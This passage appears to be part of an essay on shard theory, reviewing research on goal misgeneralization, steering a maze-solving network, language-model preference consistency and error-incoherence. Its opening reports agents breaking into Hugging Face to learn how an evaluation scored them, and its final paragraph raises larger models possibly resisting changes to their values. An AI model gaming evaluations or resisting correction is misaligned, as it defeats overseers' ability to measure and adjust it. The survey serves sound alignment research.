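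An agent that understands its own training could still work out what earns reward and aim for that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them, came closer to this than we would expect from Turner's argument. One incident does not show that they would reliably choose a high score over finishing the task.

*Shard Theory*, an overview that Pope and Turner commented on, presents the theory as a research programme that makes predictions about both people and machines. The evidence about people is mixed. Twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable, although no gene could specify a political party. Genes might influence these attitudes by changing how parts of the brain learn. That would fit the theory, but the theory does not predict which attitudes genes should affect.

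### The coin and the cheese

The best-known experiments on what trained agents pursue used small networks that played simple games. These experiments are now part of the subject's history, but they let researchers change one thing at a time.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

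In another game, the agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they pursued keys as an end in themselves, routinely collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed at various points in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without rewards there, also went for the coin. The original failure therefore depended on how narrow the training was. It is also weak evidence for shard theory, because an agent that always goes right has a single unintended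 goal.

Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) ran a better test using a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines a network that Langosco's group had trained to find a piece of cheese. The network had 3.5 million parameters, compared with billions in a typical language model. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, and reaching it earned 10 points.

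Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In others it passed the turning and headed for the corner. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing that the network would reach the cheese.

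The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk. An agent that weighed the effort of walking against the value of the cheese should have ignored the straight-line distance, because it could not walk through walls. Mini and colleagues inferred that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. A network that used straight-line distance as a crude estimate of walking distance would behave the same way.

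About halfway through its layers, the network represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found that high values in 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. The move changed in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

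They then set one number out of 32,768, in one of the 11 channels, to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than changing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

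Finally, the team recorded how the network's internal values changed when a maze contained cheese, and subtracted that difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and the researchers could make both changes at once without either disturbing the other. However, adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner difference had little effect.

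These results are good evidence that this network had two aims with partly separate machinery, but they do not show that larger systems have many such aims. A single utility function could also assign value to both the corner and the cheese, but the researchers could not have learned from it which number to change.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

Shard theory seems to predict that a language model's preferences will vary with context. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' preferences were more consistent than many people expected. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required each model to choose "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

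Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

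Larger models fitted such functions better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples would form cycles, because two of the eight ways to answer three questions are circular. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version also changed little when the researchers translated the questions or asked them in the middle of a programming task.

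The results are still compatible with values that depend on context. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One sentence at the start can therefore produce a very different ranking. A shard theorist could say that the usual instructions activate one set of influences and the role of a politician activates another. A sceptic could answer that the model was only acting, which a person with settled values can also do.

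Forced choices also make it hard to distinguish indifference from what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Even leading models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference because averaging over both orders made the utility functions fit better, but a model with a preferential gap might answer in the same way. Thornley's test of slightly improving one outcome would help to tell the two apart.

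Critics have questioned how stable such answers are. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models expressed varied considerably with the format of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that the person would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also estimate that they would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the estimates. But these were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so a model could make them badly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

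Newer models have done well on the original kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. The paper fitted separate rankings for religions, animals, countries and policies, so the figure does not show that one utility function covers all four.

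The preferences a model states on a questionnaire may also have little effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* calls this a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer connection when they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but the test measured only what they said they would do.

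*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, identified 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in hundreds of thousands of conversations with real users. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts, while others were more specific. Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries when users asked about relationships and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. Shard theory would predict this pattern, but an adviser whose only aim was to be helpful would also talk about different things to different people. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to find cases in which two values conflict and check whether the same one prevails in different contexts.

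### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided a model's total error into two parts to measure how much of it varies between attempts at the same task. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average:

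error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The model in the top row behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong target, while the one in the bottom row makes equally large errors but has no consistent wrong target.

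Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning. Because long tasks tend to be hard, the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same task for the science questions and programming tasks. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as successful as the short ones.

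Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and somewhat less coherent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent cannot average over actions it cannot undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had clear right answers and, in their view, accurate rewards. They warned that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer before failing.

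Error-incoherence does not test shard theory, because shard theory is about differences between situations, and most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured was between attempts at the same task. For example, a network that always goes to the cheese when the cheese is near and to the corner when the cheese is far away has context-dependent goals, but its error-incoherence is zero because it does the same thing each time it runs the same maze.

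### Shards and situated action

Shard theorists and Suchman both reject the idea that a central goal directs every act, but they look in different places for what gives an agent's behavior its order. A shard is part of the agent, so Mini and colleagues looked for it inside the network and tested their findings by changing the network's activations. Suchman studied the interactions between people and their circumstances. Two of her copier users lowered the feeder because of how they understood the displayed instruction and what they had said to each other. A researcher who found a "close the cover" shard in one user's brain would still have to explain how the two came to agree that the raised feeder was the cover.

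Pengi resembles shards more closely, but Agre and Chapman wired its responses by hand, whereas shards come from training. The learning Freeman described in rabbits, in work Dreyfus admired, is closer still, because finding food strengthened the connections that had been active just before. Dreyfus's account of skilled coping also has no central goal, but he would have objected to splitting a person's concern for their own life into separate influences.

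Shard theory seems to have developed independently of these earlier critics. CHAI names shard theory's starting points as reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its inputs. Mini and colleagues do not cite Suchman, Agre or Dreyfus. AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

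### Whether shards would merge

Even if training at first produces separate influences on an agent's behaviour, they may not stay separate. An agent might learn, for example, both to finish its tasks and to ask permission before doing anything risky. If it can reflect on its own behaviour, it may notice that these tendencies conflict and adopt a rule for deciding between them. After enough such decisions, it might act on one consistent set of priorities, as coherence arguments suggest.

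A defender of shard theory can reply that the existing shards would influence how they merge. An agent that values both friendship and achievement has a reason to reject any rule that discards one of them, so the merger could produce a single utility function that includes both. Such an agent would be coherent, but its goal would be more complex than making paperclips.

The theory itself implies a weakness in this reply. If a shard affects decisions only when its context activates it, a value that is inactive while the agent reflects has no influence on what the agent concludes. Somebody planning their life after a large dinner may give little weight to their love of food. Similarly, an agent that rewrote its priorities during a programming task might lose values that training had attached to conversations with people.

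People also learn values in ways that are less tied to particular situations. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a cue with a reward, but the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make learned values less dependent on context. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian after watching a film usually stops eating meat at home, at work and in restaurants, without a separate reward in each place.

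Further training can also remove the dependence on context. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin in a different place were enough to make most agents pursue the coin, because going right no longer always earned the reward. But this happened because agents were rewarded for the same thing in every level. Developers of language models often reward different behaviour in different contexts, such as frankness about history and caution about weapons, so more of this training could preserve the differences.

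Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences. They compared different models rather than following one through its training, so they could not observe whether shards merge as a system becomes more capable. They also found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. If such rankings affected behaviour, an agent whose values had merged might try to prevent developers from changing those values. They said that their results do not show present models actively resisting such changes.
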